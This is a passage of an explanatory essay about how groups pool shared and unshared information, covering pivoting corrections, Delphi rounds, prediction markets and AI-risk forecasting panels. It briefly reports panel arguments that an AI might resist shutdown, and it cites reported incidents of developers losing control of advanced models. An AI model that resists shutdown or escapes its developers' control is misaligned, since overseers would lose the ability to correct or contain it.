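| Whether a bear was on a school campus | +23 | +4 |

In the first three rows, one repeated source raised confidence almost as much as four separate ones. Inattention can't explain this, since participants could usually pick out which sources they had seen. In the experiment omitted from the table, half of the participants said beforehand that articles citing different sources were more believable. Even among them, four sources raised ratings by 20 points and one repeated source by 14, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with only about 40 of them in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

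The bear example shows that people don't simply count articles. If one student says there was a bear, three more reports of that student's claim don't add any sightings. With an economic forecast, readers may assume that four journalists chose the same expert because the expert was good. Yousif and colleagues used student essays to make that assumption less plausible, though they acknowledged that students might still have picked the most persuasive source. Such a choice is some evidence of quality, but it's hard to see why it would make one expert worth as much as four.

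### Counting the same evidence again

People can also count one source several times when they learn from each other's conclusions. Suppose Alice wants to know whether, in the next 20 years, anyone will build AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. She starts at 50%, and what she reads raises her estimate to 75%. Bob reads the same material and also reaches 75%. He then notices that Alice agrees and counts her view as further evidence.

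The articles favour "yes" by 3 to 1. Bob counts them twice and gets odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. If Carol reads them too and counts Alice's view, Bob's view and her own reading, she gets 81 to 1, or almost 99%. She has counted the articles four times, because Bob's figure already included Alice's.

This is a different error from the shared-information bias, which arises only in averaging. Bob and Carol have made their own estimates worse.

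When people do have separate evidence, repeated counting gives the most weight to whoever went first. For example, ten people might take turns estimating a biased coin's chance of landing heads, each seeing one private flip and all the earlier estimates. If everyone mistakes the earlier estimates for independent evidence, the third person counts the first flip twice, the fourth counts it four times and the tenth counts it 256 times. The tenth person believes she has evidence from 512 flips, but half of that total is the first flip counted repeatedly. If the first flip lands heads and the other nine land tails, she will estimate 50%. Someone who started by treating every possible chance as equally likely and counted each flip once would estimate 17%.

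Even people who reason well can reach agreement based on very little evidence. In experiments Sunstein describes, people guess which of two urns the experimenter is using. Two-thirds of the balls in urn A are white and two-thirds of those in urn B are dark. Each person in turn privately draws a ball, puts it back and announces a guess. In one round with urn B, the first two draws pointed to A and the next four to B, but all six people announced A. The third person was right to do so, because the two earlier announcements outweighed a single ball. From the third person on, an announcement of A revealed nothing about the speaker's own ball, so the six announcements together gave information about only two draws.

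Still, Bob would be wrong to ignore Alice's agreement completely, because it is some evidence that he has not misread the material. Suppose the material supports an estimate of 75% if he read it correctly and 25% if he misread it, and he thinks there is a 30% chance that he misread it. On his own, he should then estimate 60%. If Alice is as careful as he is and makes her mistakes independently, her agreement raises the chance that he read correctly from 70% to 84%, and his estimate should rise to 67%. More readers who agree should move him closer to 75% but never above it, because that is all the material supports even when everyone reads it correctly. If Alice and Bob tend to make the same mistakes, her agreement is weaker evidence.

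Independent observations have no such ceiling. If Alice had found different material that also favoured "yes" by 3 to 1, and both people had read their material correctly, 90% would be the right answer. To decide how much weight their agreement deserves, the group needs to know where each person got the information, as well as how many believe it.

### The dispute over real deliberation

Scholars disagree about how far the laboratory findings apply to citizens and officials who deliberate about real decisions. Sunstein is pessimistic, arguing that group members keep quiet because what others say makes them doubt their own information, or because they fear disapproval. He compares the experiments with official inquiries into the CIA's assessment of Iraqi weapons and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which found that the CIA and NASA had failed to draw out what their own employees knew.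 Investigators examined these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often deliberation fails.

Sunstein's 2006 book *Infotopia* makes a similar case. In a reply, *On Sunstein’s Infotopia*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) argues that Sunstein is often wrong to compare groups with their best member, and that the relevant comparison is between how well a group decides with deliberation and without it. Estlund therefore reads the old true-false experiment, in which groups got 66% of the answers right and individuals 62%, as support for deliberation.

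Estlund's standard is sensible, but the 66% doesn't meet it. The alternative to discussion is a vote without it, which can be more accurate than a typical individual. If five people each have a 62% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 72% of the time. Real people's errors overlap, so their votes would probably be less accurate than that, but a four-point gain over individuals doesn't show that discussion beat voting. In the grades experiment, Gigone and Hastie did compare groups with the average of their members' judgments, and discussion didn't improve accuracy.

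Estlund also suspects that psychologists design experiments to find failures, because nobody would publish the obvious successes. He predicts that 20 people working together on a college entrance test would beat the best of 20 people working alone. He may well be right, but members can often demonstrate the right answer to a test question, which they can't do with a forecast. His warning against generalising from small meetings to a whole country, where people also deliberate through speeches and essays addressed to everyone, is more convincing. Mackie (2009), in *Astroturfing Infotopia*, likewise doubts that the findings apply outside the laboratory and argues that other hypotheses could explain them.

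The two sides differ less over what to do. Sunstein wants to improve deliberation, not abolish it, and Estlund agrees that it needs improving.

The political scientist C. Daniel Myers questions the grades experiment in *Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation* (2009), pointing out that some members may have wanted to give generous grades and others strict ones. A generous member who alone knew about a student's poor attendance might have hidden it from stricter colleagues, and researchers would then have attributed the omission to the common knowledge effect. This could help explain why discussion added so little, but it doesn't explain the effect itself, which Gigone and Hastie traced to the judgments members made before they met.

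Myers later looked for the effect in groups whose members had partly conflicting interests, as people in politics usually do. *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect* (Myers, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which 117 students met in groups of three to choose between two options, such as which candidate a political club should endorse. Each student earned $10 if the group chose correctly. Each also earned $5 if the group chose the option the experimenter had assigned them to favour, and the members of a group never all favoured the same one. Each group had two clues, each of which was right two-thirds of the time. All three members knew the first clue. The second went to all three members in some groups and to only one in others.

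After the discussion, each student privately estimated the chance that the option favoured by the second clue was correct. When the clues conflicted, the right answer was 50%. The average estimate was 53% in groups where everybody had read the second clue and 49% where only one member had. If the other two had ignored what they heard, the average would have been about 39%, so this is good evidence that they used it. When the clues agreed, the averages were 69% and 68%. This is weaker evidence because even students who had read both clues barely used the second one. The right answer was 80%, and the first clue alone justified 67%.

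The task also made pooling information unusually easy. Members who lacked the second clue read that it existed and how useful it would be, so they knew what to ask about. Most people in a real meeting aren't told what information they lack.

Myers repeated the test at a real public forum in 2011, where 80 residents of a school district discussed budget cuts in groups of five. Everyone's packet contained one pair of arguments for and against cutting sports teams, and one member of each group also received a second pair. After the discussion, residents said they had thought about both pairs equally and found them equally important and convincing. But these were self-reports, and many residents probably already knew the arguments, such as the point that cuts to sports would not directly affect classroom teaching.

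Myers suggests that conflicting interests may protect groups from the common knowledge effect. This is possible, since other research has found that groups with dissenting members discuss more unshared information. But neither of his studies included groups whose members all wanted the same thing, so the simple task in the laboratory and the familiar arguments at the forum could explain the results just as well.

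## Methods for recovering information that few members hold

Ruth predicted 68 for Carl, and the other two members of her group each predicted 80. Anyone who sees only these figures can't tell whether Ruth knows something the others don't or is a harsher judge. It helps to also ask each member for a peer prediction, which is a forecast of the others' average estimate.

Ruth knows that the other two haven't read about the missed lectures, so she expects them to say 80. The other two have no reason to expect disagreement, so they also predict that their peers will say 80. The mean of the members' own estimates, f, is 76, and the mean of their peer predictions, g, is 80. The gap f − g of −4 comes entirely from what Ruth alone knows. For Ben, whose absences all three had read about, everyone estimates 68 and expects the others to say 68, so there is no gap.

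One can therefore correct the group's average by moving it further in the direction of the gap. Adding the gap once gives 72, and adding it twice gives 68, which matches the full-information estimate only by luck. If Ruth had been one of ten members, f would have been 78.8, and adding the gap twice would have lowered it only to 76.4.

The correction also depends on Ruth knowing that her information is unshared. If she wrongly assumes that everyone has read the attendance record, she will expect the others to say 68. Then g falls to 76, the gap disappears, and the group's average doesn't change.

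### Pivoting

Palley and Soll named this kind of correction "pivoting" and worked out how large it should be. If the fair coin landed heads in seven of ten shared flips, and each member of a large group has also seen ten private flips, the members weight the two sets equally and their estimates average 0.60.

To predict the others' average, a member has to guess what their private flips showed. The best guess is the member's own estimate of the coin. A sensible peer prediction therefore lies halfway between the shared figure of 0.70 and the member's own estimate, and the peer predictions average 0.65. The shared flips have half the weight in f and three-quarters of the weight in g, so moving from g to f means moving away from the shared flips and towards the private ones. There are three versions of the correction:

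Minimal pivot: f + (f − g) = 2f − g = 0.55

Neutral pivot: f + 2(f − g) = 3f − 2g = 0.50

Ideal correction: f + (f − g)/(pw) = 0.50

As before, p is the proportion of members with private evidence, here 1, and w is the weight they give it, here 0.5. The ideal correction works because the luck in the private flips averages out in a large group. If s is the shared figure and θ is the true value, then:

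θ − f = (1 − pw)(θ − s)

f − g = pw(1 − pw)(θ − s)

Dividing the second line by pw gives the first, which is the whole error of the mean.

The person combining the estimates rarely knows p or w, so the minimal pivot uses the smallest correction that the model allows, which would be ideal if pw were 1. Rilling proposed the neutral pivot and proved that, in a large crowd that fits the model, two is the largest fixed multiple of the gap that never gives a larger expected squared error than the simple mean. The table shows how much of the mean's bias remains after each pivot, with negative figures where the correction overshoots.

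| pw | Bias left by the minimal pivot | Bias left by the neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 20% | −60% |

The minimal pivot is closer to the truth when pw is above two-thirds. Rilling argues that this is rare, because it has only a 6% probability if all values of p and w are equally likely. But that assumption reflects a lack of knowledge about crowds and isn't based on a survey of real ones. Someone who recruits a panel for its members' separate expertise is trying to make both p and w high.

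Neither pivot is reliable in a very small group. The three members whose private flips showed four, five and six heads give estimates that average 0.60 and peer predictions that average 0.65. The minimal pivot therefore gives 0.55, exactly what they would get by pooling all 40 flips. The neutral pivot gives 0.50, which happens to be right for this coin, but it ignores the shared flips and uses only the 30 private ones. When Rilling drew small crowds at random from real data, the neutral pivot did poorly with about five members and improved quickly as crowds grew.

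### Knowledge weighting and the surprising overshoot

Two other methods use the same pair of answers without adding a multiple of the gap. Knowledge weighting comes from Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*. It gives more weight to members who understand what the others think, in three steps:

1. Calculate the average of everyone's estimates.
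2. Find weights that bring the weighted average of the peer predictions as close as possible to that figure.
3. Apply the same weights to the members' own estimates.

In the coin example, the actual average is 0.60. A member who estimates 0.50 predicts 0.60 for the others, halfway between 0.70 and 0.50. Members with higher estimates predict too high. Weights that make the peer predictions average 0.60 therefore make the estimates average 0.50, the right answer.

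The documentation for metaggR, a software package that does this calculation, includes an example with six judges. Their estimates are 50, 134, 206, 290, 326 and 374, which average 230. The three judges with the lowest estimates expect the others to average 26, 92 and 116, and are far off. The three with the highest estimates expect 218, 218 and 206, and are almost exactly right. The knowledge-weighted estimate is 329, close to the average of the three highest estimates.

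Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, uses the surprising overshoot method, which picks out one member's estimate instead of weighting members. Suppose ten members have private flips with 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 heads. Their estimates run from 0.50 to 0.70 and average 0.60.

1. Count the peer predictions that are higher than the average estimate. Here, nine of the ten are above 0.60.
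2. Find the point in the list of estimates that has the same proportion above it. Nine of the ten estimates are above 0.50, so the answer is 0.50.

Only three of the ten estimates are above the average of 0.60, compared with nine of the peer predictions. In a large crowd, these proportions should match if the average has no shared-information bias, so the mismatch suggests that the average is too high. In the coin experiments, Peker found that the difference between the two proportions was a good indicator of the size and direction of the error in the shared flips.

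The surprising overshoot method selects from the estimates that members gave, so it can't produce a figure outside their range. It could not have corrected the estate agents' price, because the full-information estimate was below all three agents' estimates. It also needs many estimates, spread widely enough that one of them is likely to be near the right answer.

### How well the corrections work

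In one example from Palley and Satopää's experiments, included in the metaggR data, 73 people estimated the calories in a pictured meal that contained 990. Their final estimates average 819 and their peer predictions average 776. The minimal pivot gives 863, knowledge weighting gives 865, and the neutral pivot gives 906. The package's documentation compares knowledge weighting's error of 125 calories with a typical individual's error of about 670. But most of that improvement comes from averaging the estimates, which alone reduces the error to 171. Using the peer predictions removes only another 46.

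Rilling compared the methods on twelve data sets. The table gives each method's root mean squared error on eight of them. For the basketball and general-knowledge questions, respondents estimate the probability that a team will win or that a statement is true, so always answering 50% would give an error of 0.500.

| Data set | Simple mean | Minimal pivot | Knowledge weighting | Surprising overshoot | Neutral pivot |
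|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured meals | 419 | 399 | 394 | 403 | 382 |
| Coins, all judges have their own private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, some judges have their own private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Coins, some judges have the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.428 | 0.431 |
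| Basketball, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.424 | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| General knowledge, level 1 of 5 | 0.319 | 0.274 | 0.260 | 0.236 | 0.238 |
| General knowledge, level 5 of 5 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.440 | 0.422 |

The neutral pivot beat the simple mean on all twelve data sets and had the lowest error on eight. The surprising overshoot method was best on the other four. The corrections helped most with coins, where the experimenters had built the shared and private evidence to fit the model, and with the first level of general-knowledge questions. They helped least with basketball, the only real forecasting in the set, where the neutral pivot reduced the error by 1% in one round and 3% in the other.

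In the fourth row of the table, which Palley and Soll call the nested case, the informed judges all saw the same extra flips, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. Suppose a coin is fair, but everyone in a large crowd has seen it land heads seven times in ten. Half of the crowd has also seen the same ten extra flips, with six heads. The crowd as a whole has seen 13 heads in 20 flips, so its full-information estimate is 0.65. Its mean estimate is 0.675, and if the informed half know who else has seen the extra flips, the neutral pivot corrects this to exactly 0.65. The corrected estimate is still 15 percentage points too high, because a correction can only recover information that somebody holds. In the other coin experiments, the private flips together came close to revealing the true probability of heads.

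Rilling also used the true answers to calculate which multiple of the gap would have worked best on each data set. The best multiple was above two on nine of the twelve data sets and above five on six. For calories it was 5.7, which would have lowered the error to 353. The best multiples may be this large partly because people expect others to think as they do. The person who estimated 5,000 calories for the meal above predicted that the others would average 5,000 too. Peer predictions like this shrink the gap, so a larger multiple has to make up for it. But using five everywhere would be risky. For coins where all judges had their own flips, the best multiple was 1.5. In the example with the fair coin, adding the gap five times would give 0.35, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected mean.

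In Peker's own tests, the surprising overshoot method had the lowest average error in random samples of more than 30 people from the coin data. In large samples, its errors were typically 7% or 8% smaller than those of the minimal pivot and knowledge weighting. These tests left out the nested case.

Pivoting is also weaker when the true probability is extreme. Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most with coins close to fair and less with coins that nearly always landed on one side, probably because participants' answers and peer predictions both drifted towards 50%.

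A common way to correct an average of probabilities is to push it away from 50%, on the grounds that averages tend to be too cautious. But suppose forecasters all start from a base rate of 10% and their private evidence raises their average to 20%. Pushing the average away from 50% would lower it, even though the evidence raised it. In *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2025) use the peer predictions to estimate the forecasters' common starting point, then adjust the average away from that point instead.

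*The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simpler rule performed well. The rule divides people into those who think a statement is probably true and those who think it is probably false, then adopts the average probability given by the side that better predicts the whole group's average. In the paper's illustration, two people lean towards "false" and expect an average of 55%, while four lean towards "true" and expect 75%. The actual average is 60%, so the rule adopts the minority's average probability. On 50 statements about whether a state's largest city is its capital, the rule was wrong twice, and the alternatives were wrong between 3 and 24 times. People who know that Chicago isn't the capital of Illinois usually also know that many others think it is, but an expert on an uncertain future event may not know what mistakes other people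 are making.

The evidence for all these methods is narrower than the number of papers suggests. Peker and Rilling used the same coin experiments, and they appear to have used the same 500 general-knowledge statements as Zhang and colleagues. Their results therefore agree partly because they share data. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes recent progress in combining predictions with shared information as "further mild improvements".

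*A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of ways to combine forecasts, gives more reason for caution. In it, 129 research teams submitted methods for combining 1,182 people's forecasts about economics, politics, climate and sport over six months. The teams were overconfident about how well their methods would do. No feature of the methods consistently explained their accuracy, though the main exception was that methods using past outcomes did better in politics and climate. The results concern combination methods in general rather than peer predictions in particular, but they show how often methods that seem promising fail to do better on new questions. Peer predictions are most attractive when there are no past outcomes to learn from.

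### Paying members for the group's accuracy

A group can give its members a reason to adjust their estimates in advance, instead of correcting honest estimates afterwards. Peker proposed paying everyone for the accuracy of the group's average instead of their own. Informed members then gain by exaggerating in the direction of what only they know, because they can expect the average to give that information too little weight.

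Suppose all five members of a group see the same ten coin flips, and one member also sees ten private flips. The shared flips show six heads and the private ones show seven. The informed member's best estimate is 65 heads in 100, and the other four will say 60. If the informed member reports 65, the group's average will be 61. To bring the average to 65, the informed member would have to report 85. In larger groups, the required report can be impossible. If nine uninformed members say 30 and the informed member's best estimate is 45, the informed member would have to report 180 heads in 100 flips.

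Peker tested whether people would do this. In the first experiment, with 321 students, each informed participant joined computer-generated members who repeated the shared figure, which made the problem easy to see. Participants who were paid for their group's accuracy moved further towards their private flips than those who were paid for their own accuracy. The difference averaged 4.5 points in groups of five, 6.5 in groups of ten and 3.8 in groups of thirty. The second experiment used human members, with one informed person in each group of ten, and the average shift was 3.4 points.

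These shifts are real but have little effect on the group's estimate, because when one member of ten moves by 6.5 points, the average moves by only 0.65. A scheme like this would do more in a group where many members had private information, but Peker's groups had only one informed member each. If there were several, each would have to judge how much the others would exaggerate, and if they all assumed that nobody else would, the average would overshoot. Individual behaviour also varied widely, and in the second experiment some informed members moved towards the shared flips instead.

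Peker also tried a contest in which ten informed people competed for a single prize. In theory, contestants should put more weight on their private information to avoid sharing the prize with others who gave the same answer. That motive is weak in a small contest, where ties are unlikely, and the contest had no detectable effect on the average adjustment.

If a scheme rewards exaggeration, a report of 85 no longer shows what the member believes, so nobody should use it for another purpose. Nobody should apply a pivot to it either, because that could correct the estimate twice.

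### Sharing the evidence itself

A formula such as pivoting can show that a member has information others lack, but not what that information is. If Ruth misread the attendance record, pivoting will amplify her mistake. Procedures that get members to share their evidence let others check it.

The simplest method is to have every member list their evidence before anyone states a number. If the numbers come first, Ruth learns that she is outnumbered two to one before she has mentioned the lectures, and the others learn that they agree. Early numbers may be most harmful when the group shares a mistaken starting point. In the thermometer experiment, Salahshour and colleagues found that people gave more weight to one another's estimates in groups whose first estimates had a larger common error. The size of a person's own initial error did not have this effect. However, participants in that experiment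 had no separate facts to list.

Most direct tests of full disclosure have asked groups to make choices rather than estimates. Li, Naito and Shirado, for example, made AI agents state all their facts in hidden-profile tasks. Chu and Shen ran the closest test for estimates, also with AI agents. Disclosure helped in both studies, but neither compared human groups that listed their evidence before giving numbers with groups that listed it afterwards.

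A list of facts may not be enough for a numerical estimate, because listeners also need to know how much each fact should change the figure. The estate agents could each write an amount beside every cue, such as minus $24,000 for the roof. Counting each item once would then give the full-information estimate, but the group would first have to merge items that overlap or come from the same source. If one agent deducts for old wiring and another for "dated condition", adding both could count the wiring twice.

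An experiment on simple estimation tasks supports sharing both estimates and the evidence behind them. When participants exchanged both, individual judgments and the crowd's judgment improved. Exchanging either alone had no effect.

Groups can also tell members who knows what. If the agents know that only Ann has been in the loft, they can ask her about the roof. All the students who estimated probabilities in Myers's laboratory experiment had this kind of help, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* found that showing AI agents how many people held each fact made their choices less accurate, but that is different from naming the person to ask. Telling members who knows what may also improve pivoting, because Ruth can give a useful peer prediction only if she knows what the others haven't read.

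### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method replaces a meeting with written rounds. Members answer separately, a facilitator circulates the answers without names, and members revise their own. Anonymity should make it easier for a member who holds information the others lack to disagree. It also removes the advantage of members who seem competent because they repeat what everyone knows.

But the method may not help if the facilitator circulates only numbers. Suppose each member of Ruth's group moves halfway towards the average of the other two. Ruth goes from 68 to 74, and the others go from 80 to 77. The estimates are now much closer together, but their average is still 76. Further rounds would bring everyone to 76 without anybody learning about the lectures. The average would improve only if Ruth moved a smaller fraction of the way than the others did, perhaps because she was confident in what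 she had read. If she moved a larger fraction, the average would get worse.

When members also send reasons, Ruth can report the lectures and the others can reconsider the evidence as well as the number. A related procedure, the IDEA protocol, asks experts to investigate a question, discuss it, and then make estimates, which are combined mathematically. Both procedures are designed for numerical estimates, including probabilities. A more accurate final estimate doesn't by itself show that unshared information gained weight, because members may only have corrected misunderstandings. To find out, an experimenter would have to control who holds each cue and compare cue weights with and without the reasons, as Gigone and Hastie did for ordinary meetings.

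Writing out reasons takes effort, and members paid only for accurate numbers may not bother. *Tell Me Why* (2025) analyses mathematically how to pay forecasters for explanations. It compares the value of those explanations with that of pooling forecasts alone, which it treats as a fairly strong alternative. This is the right comparison because the numbers can sometimes contain all the information, as with the three agents with separate sensor readings. In such cases, the reasons add only a chance to catch mistakes.

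### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 when Carl gets a B, a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. Ruth, who knows about the lectures, might put his chances at 20%. She can sell contracts at 60 cents and expect to gain 40 cents on each, and her selling pushes the price down. She doesn't have to persuade anyone or even mention the lectures. Her influence on the price depends on how much she is willing to bet, whereas in an average of three estimates, hers has a fixed weight of one third.

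A prediction market recovers private information only if the person who has it trades enough to move the price. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studied markets on whether people would achieve their own goals and found that prices were too high. The person with the goal often had private information that would have corrected the price. Public signs that might have substituted for it, such as the person's record and whether they had gone silent, added no detectable predictive value beyond the price, so more traders with the same public information would probably not have helped much.

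Researchers have tested markets extensively on probabilities as well as choices. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2025) compares markets with prediction polls, in which forecasters submit probabilities that are then combined. Accuracy depended substantially more on whether the forecasters were elite than on whether they used a market or a poll. This suggests that effort is better spent on finding well-informed people than on choosing between the two systems. But people forecasting real events gather their own information, so the comparison can't show how much weight a market gives to a fact that only one trader knows.

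Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu have compared markets with discussion groups using hidden-profile experiments, which control who knows what. But those tasks end in a choice rather than a numerical estimate. A market can favour the right option at a price of 55 cents when the full information would justify 95, so even a market that always picks correctly may be giving unshared facts much less weight than they deserve.

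## What members of AI-risk panels know and how they exchange it

AI experts' forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast they assume AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A global catastrophe means that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

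These figures come from a survey in May and June 2026, the ninth wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. Members give numbers and explain them in writing, but they don't have to agree. The institute reports the median, so a LEAP figure is an averaged estimate.

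Other panels have members exchange reasons before they settle on their numbers. Researchers from the University of Queensland (2026) and MIT FutureTech used the Delphi method to study AI risks. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study ran for three rounds in late 2025, and the experts could see their peers' reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute has used more intensive methods: a tournament in which teams discussed their forecasts, and a structured debate between people who strongly disagreed.

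### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI or another source of catastrophic risk. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their individual forecasts and reasons by working in teams. Each team summarised its members' arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

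The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table compares its medians for a catastrophe caused by AI with those from LEAP.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
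| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The definitions are almost the same, but the table can't show whether experts have become less worried since 2022. The panels had different members. The 2022 forecasts also covered every possible speed of progress, whereas each LEAP forecast assumes a particular one.

Participants in the tournament also estimated the risk of human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. IDM's article mentions only the figure of about 3%, so its readers wouldn't know that the superforecasters' estimate was about an eighth as high.

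Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

Participants agreed more about AI in the near term, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, and some of those forecasts have since come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Experts had given a 21.4% probability to the result AI achieved on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, and superforecasters had given it 9.3%. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, experts had given 25% and superforecasters 7.2%. These results may not justify trusting the experts more about catastrophe, because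 the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did equally well overall across 38 questions on all the tournament's subjects, and accuracy in forecasting test scores may be little guide to accuracy about the year 2100.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so for questions beyond 2030 the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. These peer predictions can help recover unshared information. However, participants predict better by knowing what everyone else has read, and evidence the others have never heard of doesn't help unless they will hear about it and change their forecasts. The scoring therefore gave participants little reason to look for new evidence about the risk itself, though the prizes for explanations did give them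 one.

Participants who were better at predicting the others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts, but the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Their scores may therefore partly measure how much information they share.

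### The debate study

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two groups had not fully considered each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. If so, a fuller exchange of arguments should have narrowed the gap between the groups.

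Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists whom the study team expected to put that chance above 10%. The team began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

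The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The researchers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI risk beforehand, and most also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts, including one from DeepMind. Members of the two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

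The study's forecasters were asked about existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or suffers a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is a stricter standard than the tournament's catastrophe. The table shows the forecasts for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
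| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to react, which anyone following the news could see without taking part in a debate. Another of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, which is closer to what pooling is supposed to achieve.

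Lack of understanding does not seem to explain why so few people changed their minds. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve limited weight without real examples. The concerned group listed much the same points for the sceptics' side. The sceptics could also explain why the concerned group thought advanced AI would be hard to make safe. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they had not engaged with each other's arguments, although some participants complained of being misunderstood.

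The study may still understate what discussion can do for an ordinary panel. The researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already defended low estimates in the tournament. In the experiment on job candidates, students who had committed to one candidate judged new facts in that candidate's favour. People without a position to defend might have changed their estimates more.

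### What most panellists have seen, and what only some know

Much of what these panels discuss is public. Hadshar's summary of the team discussions includes arguments about whether AI will keep improving as developers use more computing power, whether it could reach people in remote places, and whether it might try to stop humans from shutting it down. Panellists can find such arguments in published work. Base rates (how often something has happened in comparable cases) are usually public too.

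Benchmark results are also public, but panellists don't all see them at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question was about a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. The median expert expected the best result by the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Only members who answered after that could have known the result, but the published median combines answers from before and after the announcement.

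A whole survey can go out of date in the same way. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of the American national security community, closed before a series of cybersecurity incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models. One person involved in the survey was sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

Other knowledge belongs to specialists. In the debate study, a sceptic with the alias Blake admitted having no expertise on a question about the price of computing power and invited corrections. Someone who works with AI chips could have supplied that expertise. The Delphi panel included two employees of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, who might know about attempted frauds that an academic would not hear about. The experts in the 2022 tournament included graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and teams discussed whether AI could cause a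 catastrophe with biological weapons.

Specialist knowledge of this kind is the most promising material for discussion, since the people who have it are usually free to explain it. But we can't tell from the team summaries how well they shared it. Hadshar lists biological weapons among the dangers that teams raised, but doesn't record how many members of each team knew enough biology to judge them. An argument may have appeared in a summary because one biologist explained it well, or because everyone had already read it online.

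### Knowledge that members cannot share

Employees of AI companies may know things they aren't allowed to repeat. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed a system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release. Anthropic said Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. Its staff used Model 2 and another model, Mythos 5, heavily for coding, for work done by AI agents and for generating data.

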